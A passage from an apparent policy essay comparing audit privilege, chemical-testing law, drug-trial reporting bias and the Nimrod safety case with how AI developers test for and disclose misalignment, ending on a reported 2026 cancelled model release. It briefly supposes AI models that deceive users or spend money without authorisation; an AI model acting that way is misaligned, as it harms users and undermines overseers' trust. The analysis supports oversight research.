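Disclosure may also help predict how a company will behave later. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, while regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. An earlier version of the study found strong evidence of both changes at facilities with clean records, but no such evidence at those with worse ones. This is hard to reconcile with Stafford's finding that facilities with poor records gained the larger reduction in inspections. If Stafford is right, regulators cut inspections most at the facilities where disclosure was the least reliable sign of improvement. Because companies chose whether to disclose, even the improvement at facilities with clean records might have happened without the policy.

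### Whether audit reports should be secret

Opponents argue that audit privileges hide wrongdoing. A privilege can keep a report away from regulators and from neighbours suing over pollution. Arlen and Kraakman add that a privilege protects the employees responsible, which removes much of an audit's deterrent value. The EPA considered the more far-reaching state policies too broad, called them "secrecy and amnesty", and threatened to withdraw regulatory authority from states that adopted them.

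Supporters reply that many of these reports wouldn't exist without the privilege, so nobody loses access to them. This is a good argument for audits that a company would otherwise have skipped, but not for audits it would have run anyway, perhaps because it had no other way to comply with the law. For those, the privilege conceals evidence without adding any testing. The EPA's disclosure data can't be used to estimate how many audits fall into each group, because they leave out the audits that companies kept to themselves.

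Scholars also disagree about how companies would respond to the protection. The legal scholar David Dana argued in 1996 that privileges would lead companies to spend less on preventing violations and more on auditing. Arlen and Kraakman agreed that spending would shift but thought this desirable, since companies were auditing too little. They worried mainly that a privilege keeps the chance of punishment low, so fines might have to be larger than some companies can pay.

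In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) propose linking fines to a company's own investigative effort. In one version, when a company's audit helps the regulator discover a violation, the regulator reduces the fine by enough to offset the extra risk of detection from the audit. Auditing then doesn't raise the company's expected fines, the regulator can still use the audit report, and the company doesn't have to confess to qualify for the reduction.

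Secrecy could do more harm with AI than with pollution. A regulator can measure emissions from a chimney without the company's audit report, but an AI developer's own tests may be the only evidence of misalignment before release. A legal privilege that keeps those findings secret, unlike a smaller penalty for reporting them, could therefore leave a regulator with no evidence for blocking the model.

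## Product-safety law: untested chemicals, duties to test and duties to report

Makers of industrial chemicals, like AI developers, usually know their products best and are best placed to test them. For decades, US law let them sell most chemicals unless a regulator could show a risk, so the industry's record shows how companies behave under something close to a rule-in standard. Companies left most of these chemicals untested. Their reasons are less clear, because a company may skip a test for fear of the result or just to save money.

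### A regulator that needed evidence to get evidence

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the EPA restrict a chemical that presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It covers most industrial chemicals, but not products with their own laws, such as drugs and pesticides. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) explains that the original version put the burden of proof on the EPA. To order tests on a chemical already on sale, the agency first had to issue a regulation, which took between two and ten years. It also had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large quantities would reach people or the environment. By the mid-2000s, the EPA had reviewed about 2% of the 62,000 chemicals on sale when its reviews began in 1979, and had required tests on fewer than 200.

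A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA and could start production unless the agency acted within 90 days. The company had to hand over any test results it already had, but didn't have to run any tests. Only 15% of these notices contained health or safety test data.

In 1998, the EPA looked for toxicity data on the roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts over a million pounds a year. It found no public data for nearly half of them and a full set of basic data for 7%.

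A 1984 National Research Council survey compares these chemicals with products that face stricter rules. The legal scholar Wagner (1997) reproduces it in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*.

| Type of chemical | No toxicity data | Enough data for a complete health assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% | 18% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 38% | 10% |
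| Food additives | 46% | 5% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% | 2% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 78% | 0% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 76% | 0% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 82% | 0% |

Companies had tested drugs and pesticides the most, and the law generally requires them to test these products before sale. This suggests that legal requirements produce data. It doesn't show whether companies skipped the other tests to avoid the expense or to avoid bad news, since a requirement would make them test in either case.

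### Why a company might prefer not to know

Wagner argues that US tort law, which governs claims for compensation, gives chemical companies a reason to avoid research. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must show that the chemical can cause that cancer and that it probably did so in this case. This requires scientific studies that often only the manufacturer could realistically pay for. Without the manufacturer's research, victims usually have no case, and if that research finds a danger, it may give them the evidence they need.

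Testing well doesn't reliably protect a company either. Some states excuse a manufacturer that kept up with the best available science, but others don't, and the plaintiff can often choose where to sue. Even in a state with this defence, a court may decide that the company's tests fell slightly short. The company then loses the defence, and the plaintiff can use any worrying results against it.

Some gaps in the evidence aren't the manufacturer's fault, because no practical amount of testing would close them. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to expose three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. Wagner calls such questions, which scientists can ask but can't answer, "trans-scientific". Other uncertainties are preventable, because the manufacturer could resolve them with a reasonable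 amount of testing. Even so, courts have generally made the injured person bear both kinds of uncertainty.

The same distinction is useful for AI. A developer can't fairly be blamed for failing to rule out every rare form of misalignment, but if it doesn't run a known test for a known kind of deception, the resulting uncertainty is preventable.

*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) extends the argument from tort law to markets and regulation, and describes the result as an "ignorance equilibrium", in which nobody gains by changing course alone. A company gains little from good results, because no study can prove a chemical completely safe, buyers can't easily check the company's claims, and competitors may use the results for free. Bad results can bring lawsuits, lost sales and demands for more tests. Buyers mostly assume that products are safe, so an untested chemical can look better than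 a tested one with a possible problem. In Wagner's account, buyers usually don't notice when a firm says nothing, whereas in Polinsky and Shavell's model they became suspicious.

Wagner's theory also predicts that companies will resist other people's research. If a finding would cost a company $50 million, the company could gain by spending anything up to that amount to prevent the research. Outside testing is therefore a less complete answer to strategic ignorance than it seems, especially if the testers need the company's cooperation.

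But ignorance doesn't always protect a company. In one Missouri case, the court excused the plaintiffs from proving their exact exposure because a chemical plant's failure to monitor its toxic releases had made proof impossible. The makers of silicone breast implants had done little testing, and juries awarded punitive damages in about two-thirds of the verdicts for plaintiffs. Wagner suggests that judges and juries sometimes bend the rules on causation when they think a company should have tested. Staying ignorant still helps a company avoid liability when nobody connects an illness to its product, because those cases never reach court.

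### Whether cost explains the missing tests

A thorough study of whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2–4 million in the mid-1990s. For a chemical with modest sales, that cost alone could explain why the manufacturer didn't commission one. But a simple laboratory screen, the Salmonella assay, cost $2,000–$4,000. At $3,000 each, screening 36,000 untested chemicals would have cost $108 million, less than half the average cost of developing one new drug at the time.

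Cost is therefore a good explanation for the lack of thorough tests but a poor one for the lack of cheap screens. If a cheap screen finds something, however, the company may have to pay for larger studies, even if the first result turns out to be a false alarm. A company that skips the screen for this reason is avoiding both expense and knowledge, and the two motives are hard to separate.

When the EPA required two animal studies on each of four chemicals, it estimated their cost at $24,000 to $36,000 a year over 15 years, less than a tenth of one percent of annual sales for each chemical. Monsanto, which had a reputation for taking safety seriously, and the industry's trade association both called the cost burdensome.

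The survey's figures on production volume are also evidence that cost wasn't the only reason companies didn't test. A test costs the same however much of a chemical a company sells, so companies should find it easier to justify testing the chemicals they sell the most of. But the share of chemicals with no data was about the same above and below a million pounds of production a year. The National Research Council also found no relationship between how much a chemical had been tested and how much concern the Council thought it deserved. The comparison by volume isn't perfect, because a bulk chemical can earn very little per pound, but a company that was only trying to save money would probably have spread its tests differently.

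Some individual cases are stronger evidence against manufacturers. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons. It checked whether leftover tampons met its specifications, but by the time of a later trial it had never studied whether tampon use was related to vaginal infection. When the government's disease-control agency investigated an outbreak of toxic shock syndrome in 1980, its second study took three to four weeks to identify the bacteria responsible and the connection with tampons. A large company could surely have afforded such a study. Because these cases come from lawsuits that went badly for the manufacturer, they show that some companies avoided affordable research, but not how many did.

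Wagner also tried to measure the effect of litigation, using 43 chemicals. The number of epidemiological studies of a chemical (studies of disease in people exposed to it) had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of published court opinions about it. This correlation could arise because research invites lawsuits, because lawsuits attract researchers, or because an obviously dangerous chemical attracts both. A few chemicals also have a large influence on it, since most of the 43 had no epidemiological studies and the three forms of xylene are counted separately, each with the same 14 opinions and 16 studies. Laboratory studies, which manufacturers can more easily do themselves, showed no such relationship with court opinions. Wagner concedes that there is no way to prove that tort rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about hidden dangers.

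The history of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, suggests that even the maker of a safe product can have reason to fear research. Lawsuits rose sharply after a 1979 study suggested a link with birth defects, and the drug left the market in 1983. Later evidence indicated that it caused birth defects extremely rarely, if ever. A company that had seen this might avoid further research on a product it believed to be safe. But Bendectin's maker had done little testing before selling the drug, which contributed to its early defeats in court.

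### Studies that companies had but didn't report

Some of the missing data existed in company files. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a manufacturer to tell the EPA about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. Companies complained that the high penalties for late reporting discouraged them from searching old files for studies they should have submitted. In response, the EPA (1991) announced a one-time programme to encourage companies to audit their files and submit what they found.

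Lin reports that companies volunteered 11,000 studies in return for substantially reduced penalties, apparently under this programme. This is evidence that large penalties can lead companies to withhold unfavourable findings, and that temporarily reducing the penalties can lead them to disclose those findings. The studies also complicate the claim that companies chose ignorance, and Wagner's view in 1997 that widespread secret research was unlikely, given what had happened to companies whose secret research was exposed. Companies could volunteer these studies only because someone had already done them. The people who ran the tests may have known about a danger while regulators, customers and perhaps the company's own senior managers did not.

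The same thing happened on a smaller scale after the EPA's 1998 study, when the agency and the industry set up a voluntary programme to fill the gaps for high-volume chemicals. Companies agreed to sponsor most of the chemicals, but by 2007 they had made final submissions for only about half of those. They ran new tests in relatively few cases, and mostly submitted unpublished results they already had or estimated a chemical's toxicity from its similarity to others.

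So companies had done more testing than surveys of public data show. The trade association's own analysis found full basic data for 47% of the chemicals it examined, compared with 7% in the EPA's study. Likewise, when no finding about an AI has been published, it may be that nobody ran the test, or that someone ran it and kept the result private.

### What happened when the rules changed

A 2016 amendment to the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the EPA order a company to test a chemical without first writing a regulation. The EPA must also reach a conclusion about the risk from each new chemical before the company may sell it. Previously, the company could go ahead if the agency didn't respond. This change moves the law on new chemicals towards a rule-out standard. But the law still doesn't require a basic set of tests with every application, and for chemicals already on sale, the data improve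 only as fast as the EPA asks for them. Outsiders can apply some pressure because the act lets citizens petition the agency and sue over how it implements the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*.

The European Union went further with its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007. A company generally can't make or import more than one tonne of a chemical per year without registering it and supplying safety data, and larger volumes require more data. The rule's slogan is "no data, no market". It applies to old chemicals as well as new ones, so a company can't protect its sales by not looking for hazards.

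Companies responded by registering more than 20,000 substances, which produced far more organised information than the US system had. But a German government review in 2018 found that about a third of the files it examined for the highest-volume chemicals didn't meet the requirements. Companies can sometimes estimate a chemical's effects from those of a similar one instead of testing it. This saves money and spares animals, but it also lets companies choose a comparison that makes their chemical look safe. The regulation originally required the European agency to check only 5% of the files in each volume band.

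A company with an incomplete file might have been hiding something, saving money or making an honest mistake, and each of these is more likely when the company doesn't expect anyone to check. The rule did make it much harder to sell a chemical with no data at all. Regulators who adopted a similar rule for misalignment tests would need to budget for reading the results, or they could end up with many poor ones.

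### Making ignorance more expensive

US product liability law already requires manufacturers to test. According to an influential summary of the law that Lin quotes, "A seller is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal." Unlike willful blindness, this imputed knowledge doesn't require the company to have suspected anything. A company that fails to run a reasonable test is treated like one that ran it and ignored the result.

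The duty to test works fairly well when a power tool injures its owner, because the owner knows what caused the injury. It is much weaker for chemicals. Courts generally won't hear a claim that a company failed to test unless the plaintiff can show that the failure led to an injury, and to show that, the plaintiff needs the studies the company didn't do. The duty would likewise work better for an AI agent that deletes a customer's files than for a model that subtly misleads millions of people, since few of them could show what it had done to them.

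In 1997, Wagner proposed shifting this burden. If a company hadn't done minimal testing, courts would presume that its product had caused any serious harm it might plausibly have caused, unless the company proved otherwise. If the company had tested thoroughly and found the product safe, it would be immune from lawsuits. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

The proposal reverses the advantage of not knowing, but it also shows how hard it is to decide how much testing is enough. Wagner suggested the Salmonella assay as a temporary minimum. By some estimates, it misses more than half of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents. A company that ran this one test and published the result would return to the ordinary rules, under which the injured person bears the burden of proof. Thorough testing could cost up to 100,000 times as much, so most companies would probably stop at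 the minimum. Wagner accepted this because she thought clear requirements would prevent endless arguments in court and a little testing would be better than none.

Lin would let public authorities use the law of public nuisance to act before anyone is hurt. Under this law, a government can sue to stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the general public, such as the right to use a highway or breathe clean air. Lin argues that selling an untested chemical is a public nuisance because it puts public health at risk and leaves people without the information to protect themselves. A court could then order the company to run tests without proof that the chemical had made anyone ill.

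Treating a failure to test as a public nuisance would make it a legal problem in its own right, which neither ordinary tort law nor a bare rule-in standard does. However, critics complain that public nuisance has no clear limits, and many courts require the defendant to control the source of the nuisance, which is hard to show once a product has been sold. A judge would also have to decide which tests were necessary. Lin prefers litigation partly because a law requiring comprehensive tests would face strong political resistance and might drive useful chemicals off the market.

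In a more recent proposal, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) puts more emphasis on companies that distort research as well as those that avoid it. She argues that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. She builds on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", in which a court orders a company to pay for research into the dangers of its product. This could help where only the company can afford the research. It would help less if the company could choose the researchers and the methods.

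### Duties to report, and the trouble with recalls

Once a product is on sale, section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report safety problems to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. They must report immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, breaks a safety rule, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

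The Commission's regulations give a company 24 hours to report once it has such information. If the company isn't sure whether it has to report, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The regulations also treat a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking due care to find out whether complaints were true, so a manufacturer that receives several reports of burning heaters can't avoid the duty by not reading them.

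Cost is a weaker excuse here than it is for testing before sale, because customers have already done part of the work by reporting the problem. But the duty depends on someone noticing the problem. Users might well complain about an AI agent that spent their money without authorisation, but they would be much less likely to complain about one that had successfully deceived them. The rule also doesn't specify how hard a company must look for problems before the first complaint arrives.

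Reporting a defect often leads to a recall, and the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar has argued that liability can discourage companies from recalling dangerous products. One reason is that a recall alerts people who have already been hurt. Suppose a recall would cost a company $4 million and prevent ten injuries, and the company would have to pay $1 million for each injury. With no other claims, the recall would save the company $6 million. But if it also led ten people with earlier injuries to realise what had caused them and successfully claim $1 million each, the company would lose $4 million by recalling the product, even though the recall would still prevent $10 million of harm.

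The company in this example would willingly pay for the recall itself, but it wants to avoid the claims that a recall would prompt from earlier victims. An AI developer can often withdraw a model from its own servers quickly and at little direct cost, but it would face the same problem if the withdrawal helped past users to sue. One remedy is to make the penalty for failing to report larger than the extra claims. Another is to stop courts from treating the recall as an admission of fault, though victims could still learn about the defect.

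### Meta's research on young users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, studied how its products affected people. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal findings, including some suggesting that Instagram made body-image problems worse for some teenage girls. States, school districts and families sued Meta, and their lawyers used its research to argue that it had known about the harm.

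In a court filing that became public in November 2025, school districts alleged that Meta had abandoned a research project after an unwelcome result. People who stopped using Facebook for a week had reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it had ended the project because the method was flawed. In early 2026, lawyers showed internal research to jurors in a Los Angeles trial over harm to a young user.

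Some evidence suggests that fear of litigation affected later research. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told a US Senate committee that the company's lawyers had restricted research into risks to children in virtual reality. The following month, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that attorney–client privilege didn't protect certain communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers about limiting or blocking findings. Meta disputed the accusations and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including the safety and well-being of young people.

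Meta could easily afford this research, so if it did hold back, cost is unlikely to be the reason. Doubts about a study's method are a more plausible innocent explanation. But these accounts don't establish that Meta did less research overall, or that other companies cut theirs after seeing what happened to Meta. The number of approved studies can't show whether Meta held back either, because a company could approve many studies while steering them away from the questions whose answers would hurt it most in court.

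## Studies of the evidence firms submit to win approval

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the US until its trials persuade the FDA that the medicine works and is safe enough. This is close to a rule-out standard, so the company has a strong reason to run trials and needs them to succeed. Researchers can measure how much this pressure distorts the evidence by comparing what companies publish with the FDA's own trial files, which anyone can consult. Engineers face similar pressure when they write a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough to use.

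### Antidepressant trials in FDA files and in journals

In 2008, the psychiatry researcher Erick Turner and co-authors compared the FDA's record of antidepressant trials with the record of the same trials in the medical journals that doctors read. A company seeking approval sends the FDA its plan for each trial in advance and must report all the results, so it can't easily hide a failed trial or switch to a different measure of success. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022).

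| | 12 older drugs, approved 1987–2004 | 4 newer drugs, approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average benefit in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The benefit is the difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, in standard deviations.)

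About half of the older trials succeeded, and companies published nearly all of those. They left 23 of the 74 trials unpublished, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. Companies published about 11 more unsuccessful trials in a form that conflicted with the FDA's conclusion. The published benefit was about a third larger than the one in the FDA's files. For individual drugs, the FDA's figure was between 10% and 41% lower than the published one.

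The missing papers misled doctors and patients more than the FDA, which had the full results. The comparison shows what companies do when they control what outsiders see. It also shows that a regulator can largely avoid being misled by selective reporting if it learns about every trial before the results come in.

Reporting improved for the newer drugs. The exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Those doses had mostly done well, so companies had less to hide. There was no sign of selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

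Companies still left six unsuccessful trials unpublished, five of them for one drug, vilazodone. Two failed trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined paper that reported a positive result. Combining the trials would not have been enough to produce that result, but the paper also departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out. It didn't report the disappointing results of the separate trials until the fifth page of its results section.

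New rules probably explain part of the improvement. From 2005, leading journals required companies to register a trial publicly before it began, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. In the list of newer trials, all 22 with a registry number reached the journals in some form, but only two of the eight without one did. Registration wasn't random, though, and antidepressant makers also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over their missing trials. Turner and colleagues accept that the companies might have improved without the new rules.

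### Whether the sponsor predicts the result

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has examined whether industry funding affects trial results across medicine. Its 2012 review combined 48 studies and found that industry-funded trials were 1.32 times as likely as independent trials to report a positive outcome, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If half of independent trials were positive, about two-thirds of industry-funded trials would be. Lundh and co-authors updated the review in 2017 with 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the update's results as the same as, or similar to, those of earlier reviews.

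Companies may choose to pay for trials of drugs that are more likely to work, so this gap doesn't measure dishonesty. The 2012 review also found that industry trials were no worse than others on most measures of quality, such as the risk of bias from the way researchers ran them. One possible explanation it found was that the industry trials' authors drew conclusions that the data didn't justify. A reviewer who checks only whether a company ran its test properly could therefore miss much of the problem.

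Recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials with some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry alone paid for and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general, since doctors are more likely to cite a trial if the treatment worked.

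### Where the results looked mostly honest

Researchers can also look for manipulation in the distribution of p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug were no better than its comparison, and researchers usually call a result "significant" if it is below 5%. If companies often nudged disappointing results below that threshold, an unusual number of p-values would be just under 5%. Studies of academic journals have found this pattern.

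Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, found no such spike in 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry. (They had to exclude Colgate-Palmolive, which had entered exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently by mistake.)

One pattern in companies' results looked suspicious. The share that were significant rose from 45.7% in phase II trials, which are typically small, to 70.6% in the larger phase III trials, on which approval mostly depends. For universities and public bodies, the share was about 35% in both phases.

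A company can produce this pattern honestly by dropping drugs that do badly in phase II. Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how strongly companies' decisions to continue depended on the early results, then calculated how much of the rise this selection could explain.

| Sponsor | Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | Explained by dropping weak drugs | Unexplained |
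|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 18.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 7.4 points | 18.4 points |

The unexplained part could easily be chance for the largest companies, but for smaller ones it was too large for that. The number of phase III results from smaller companies also jumped at the 5% significance threshold and stayed high beyond it, which suggests that some of them withheld failures. Smaller companies may have less reputation to lose and more to gain from a single drug. The trials' secondary measurements, which matter less for approval, showed no such jump.

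These estimates rest on the assumption that phase III results are, on average, as strong as phase II results for similar drugs. But larger trials reach significance more easily, which could make the unexplained part look too big. Some good phase II results are also lucky and won't repeat, which could make it look too small. The registry lacks results that companies never entered, and larger companies comply better with the duty to enter them.

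So a high pass rate isn't enough to show that anyone has manipulated a test. An AI developer that abandoned its most worrying models early would also report mostly null results on the models it kept. Adda and colleagues add that compulsory registration could discourage companies from running trials, and they call for research to measure this effect. Polinsky and Shavell predicted the same effect for compulsory disclosure.

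### How a company can get the result it needs

A company can choose a comparison that its drug is likely to win, such as a rival drug at a low dose. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* looked at 192 trials that compared a statin, which lowers cholesterol, with another drug. The conclusions favoured the drug being tested in 49% of the trials and its rival in 15%. Newer drugs may have been better, so the difference doesn't prove that the comparisons were unfair.

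Registration does little to prevent this, because a company can register an unfair comparison and then run it. To stop it, someone has to object to the plan before the trial starts. Publishing the plan lets outsiders criticise it, but this may not change the results much. Among the 409 prominent trials, 90% of those with a full plan available favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of the others. That difference could be due to chance.

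A company can also measure several outcomes and emphasise the best one. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* calculates that with four independent measures and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 18.5%. To address this, the 2007 law requires companies to declare their outcome measures within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The lack of a spike in the registry's p-values is consistent with such rules working, although no comparable set of results exists from before registration.

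Researchers who declare which outcome they will measure can still choose how to analyse it. *Identification Design* (2025) cites a review of research on 3,140 trials. The review found that 46–82% of the relevant trials had discrepancies in how researchers reported adjusting for differences between patients.

A company can also benefit from luck by choosing when to stop a trial. If it checks its results at five evenly spaced points and stops the first time they are significant, a useless drug succeeds about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Fixing the number of patients in advance or setting a stricter threshold for each check controls the error rate exactly, but only if the company follows its plan. A regulator may need dated raw data to confirm that it did. A developer that wants a null result from a misalignment test is tempted to do the opposite and stop while the results still show no misalignment.

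If one trial fails, the company can run another. The FDA's files contain seven trials of vilazodone, of which two succeeded. Under the simplified FDA rule that Bates and colleagues analysed, a useless drug has a 0.0625% chance of succeeding in two trials out of two, but about a 1.2% chance of succeeding in at least two out of seven, which is 19 times as high. That chance is still low, so the five failures don't show that vilazodone is useless. They do lower the estimate of how well it works, from 0.28 in the journals to 0.16 in the FDA's files. The safeguard is for the regulator to see every trial. The FDA did so here and still approved the drug, so a full record doesn't guarantee a strict decision.

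Finally, a company can withhold its failures from everyone else. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) shows that outsiders can't tell from published results alone what proportion of trials is missing. A registry helps because it lists trials whether or not anyone publishes them. The paper's models of insomnia, antidepressant and diabetes trials assume that outsiders can find results for between 60% and 79% of registered trials.

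Enforcement of the US reporting law has been weak. By the time of Turner and colleagues' 2022 study, the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

Registration also can't reveal a harm that a company has recorded under another name. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that companies testing antidepressants had classified suicidal thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability", or counted the patients as dropouts. Outsiders with the raw data could correct this, but data were available for only five of the 409 prominent trials, too few to judge what wider access would do.

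Even raw data can be false, and it takes an inspector to find out. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, independent repeat measurements were part of a set of changes that made auditors report more truthfully.

Misalignment tests are easier to skew than most of these trials because a developer that wants a null result benefits from shallow testing. A company testing whether a drug works wants to find an effect, and a small or careless trial makes a real effect harder to find, so the company has a reason to pay for a sensitive test. (The median antidepressant trial had about 148 patients in the older group of trials and 440 in the newer group.) Drug trials are more like misalignment tests when they look for side effects, but Turner and colleagues' comparison didn't cover those.

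### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases became common in Britain after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, and the nuclear, rail and defence industries now use them. A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use", and breaks it into smaller claims about each hazard until evidence can support every one. This gives the writer a lot of freedom to choose the argument and evidence.

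On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

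The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They were therefore documenting a conclusion they had already reached.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the Nimrod safety case did not properly deal with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave also complained that consultants often made military safety cases long to justify their invoices.

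The manufacturers wanted to finish a contract, but the inquiry attributed the safety case's flaws to complacency at least as much as to money. Evidence can become biased without anyone lying if everyone who prepares it already believes the answer. Investigators studied this safety case because the aircraft crashed, so we can't infer from it how many others are as bad.

### The dispute over safety cases

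Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She set out her criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised it in 2014 on a mailing list for safety engineers. Her first objection was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and a reviewer who reads the argument is prone to the same bias.

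Leveson also doubted that regulators could find enough experts to judge whatever argument a company chose to make. Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore oil installations, while the US had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson preferred detailed rules based on past experience. If the regulator specifies the process, a company can't select which information to present.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped design the British and Australian safety-case systems for offshore oil, replied that those systems rely on a regulator to challenge each case to guard against confirmation bias. He also rejected the claim in Leveson's paper that offshore oil had a much higher accident rate under safety cases, because the paper gave no source for it and North Sea data didn't support it. He pointed to a 2003 review that found good support for the view that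 safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before.

Detailed rules don't remove the need for a safety argument. Whoever writes the rules must have had some reason to think they would make a product safe, but *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* notes that standards bodies generally don't record this reasoning. A safety case at least puts the reasoning in writing, so critics can challenge it. This matters for AI because nobody has decades of misalignment accidents on which to base detailed rules.

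Neither side has much evidence about outcomes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, support safety cases but concede that there has been little serious research into whether they improve safety. They consider confirmation bias a credible criticism, and note that hardly anyone has measured the effectiveness of other safety activities either. In the 2014 discussion, Andrew Rae, another safety researcher, defended safety cases in principle but compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 mph when everyone drives it at 50. He wasn't convinced that any industry consistently used them properly.

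Some proposed remedies try to build criticism into the process. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" but wanted to rename them "risk cases" and have the armed services or their regulator write them instead of the manufacturer. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes that a safety case's writers stop after each step and look for evidence that the claim is false, or that their evidence doesn't support it. Independent reviewers would then examine the result. The paper illustrates the method with an insulin pump but doesn't test whether it reduces bias. The independent review probably matters more than the writers' own search, because the writers would be looking for objections that could delay their own product.

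### Biased records and missing records

Biased evidence still leaves a record that other people can check. Turner and his colleagues could correct published estimates of antidepressants' benefit because companies had run the trials and the FDA had kept the results. The Nimrod inquiry could identify the risks that the safety case had left unresolved. For the thousands of industrial chemicals that companies had never tested, no such record existed, and outsiders who wanted to know the dangers had to start the research from scratch.

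This is an advantage of requiring evidence, but it depends on who holds the record. When other researchers asked the FDA for its files on six antidepressants, the agency left out key figures for nine failed trials, according to *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*. The researchers found the figures for four of those trials on a drug company's website. If an AI developer kept only its best test results, or deleted the transcripts of the others, its evidence would be biased and nobody could correct the bias.

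Biased evidence can also do harm that an acknowledged gap would not. Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security. People who know a product is untested may at least be careful with it. Correcting biased evidence can take a long time. Turner and his co-authors published their first comparison more than 20 years after the FDA approved the oldest drug in it. AI developers often replace a model within months, so a correction would be of little use unless a regulator checked the evidence before release.

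## What AI developers have looked for, found and reported

When an AI model goes on sale, usually only its developer and the testers it invited have checked how it behaves. The developer also decides what the results mean and how much of them to publish. Some of the tests in 2025 and 2026 were limited, but developers also published many unwelcome findings about their own models, and OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 because of such findings. This record only partly fits what we would expect if blocking releases only for demonstrated danger discouraged developers from looking for misalignment, which is many limited tests and few unwelcome findings.

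### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI planned to put a model called GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day, on the eve of its annual developer conference.

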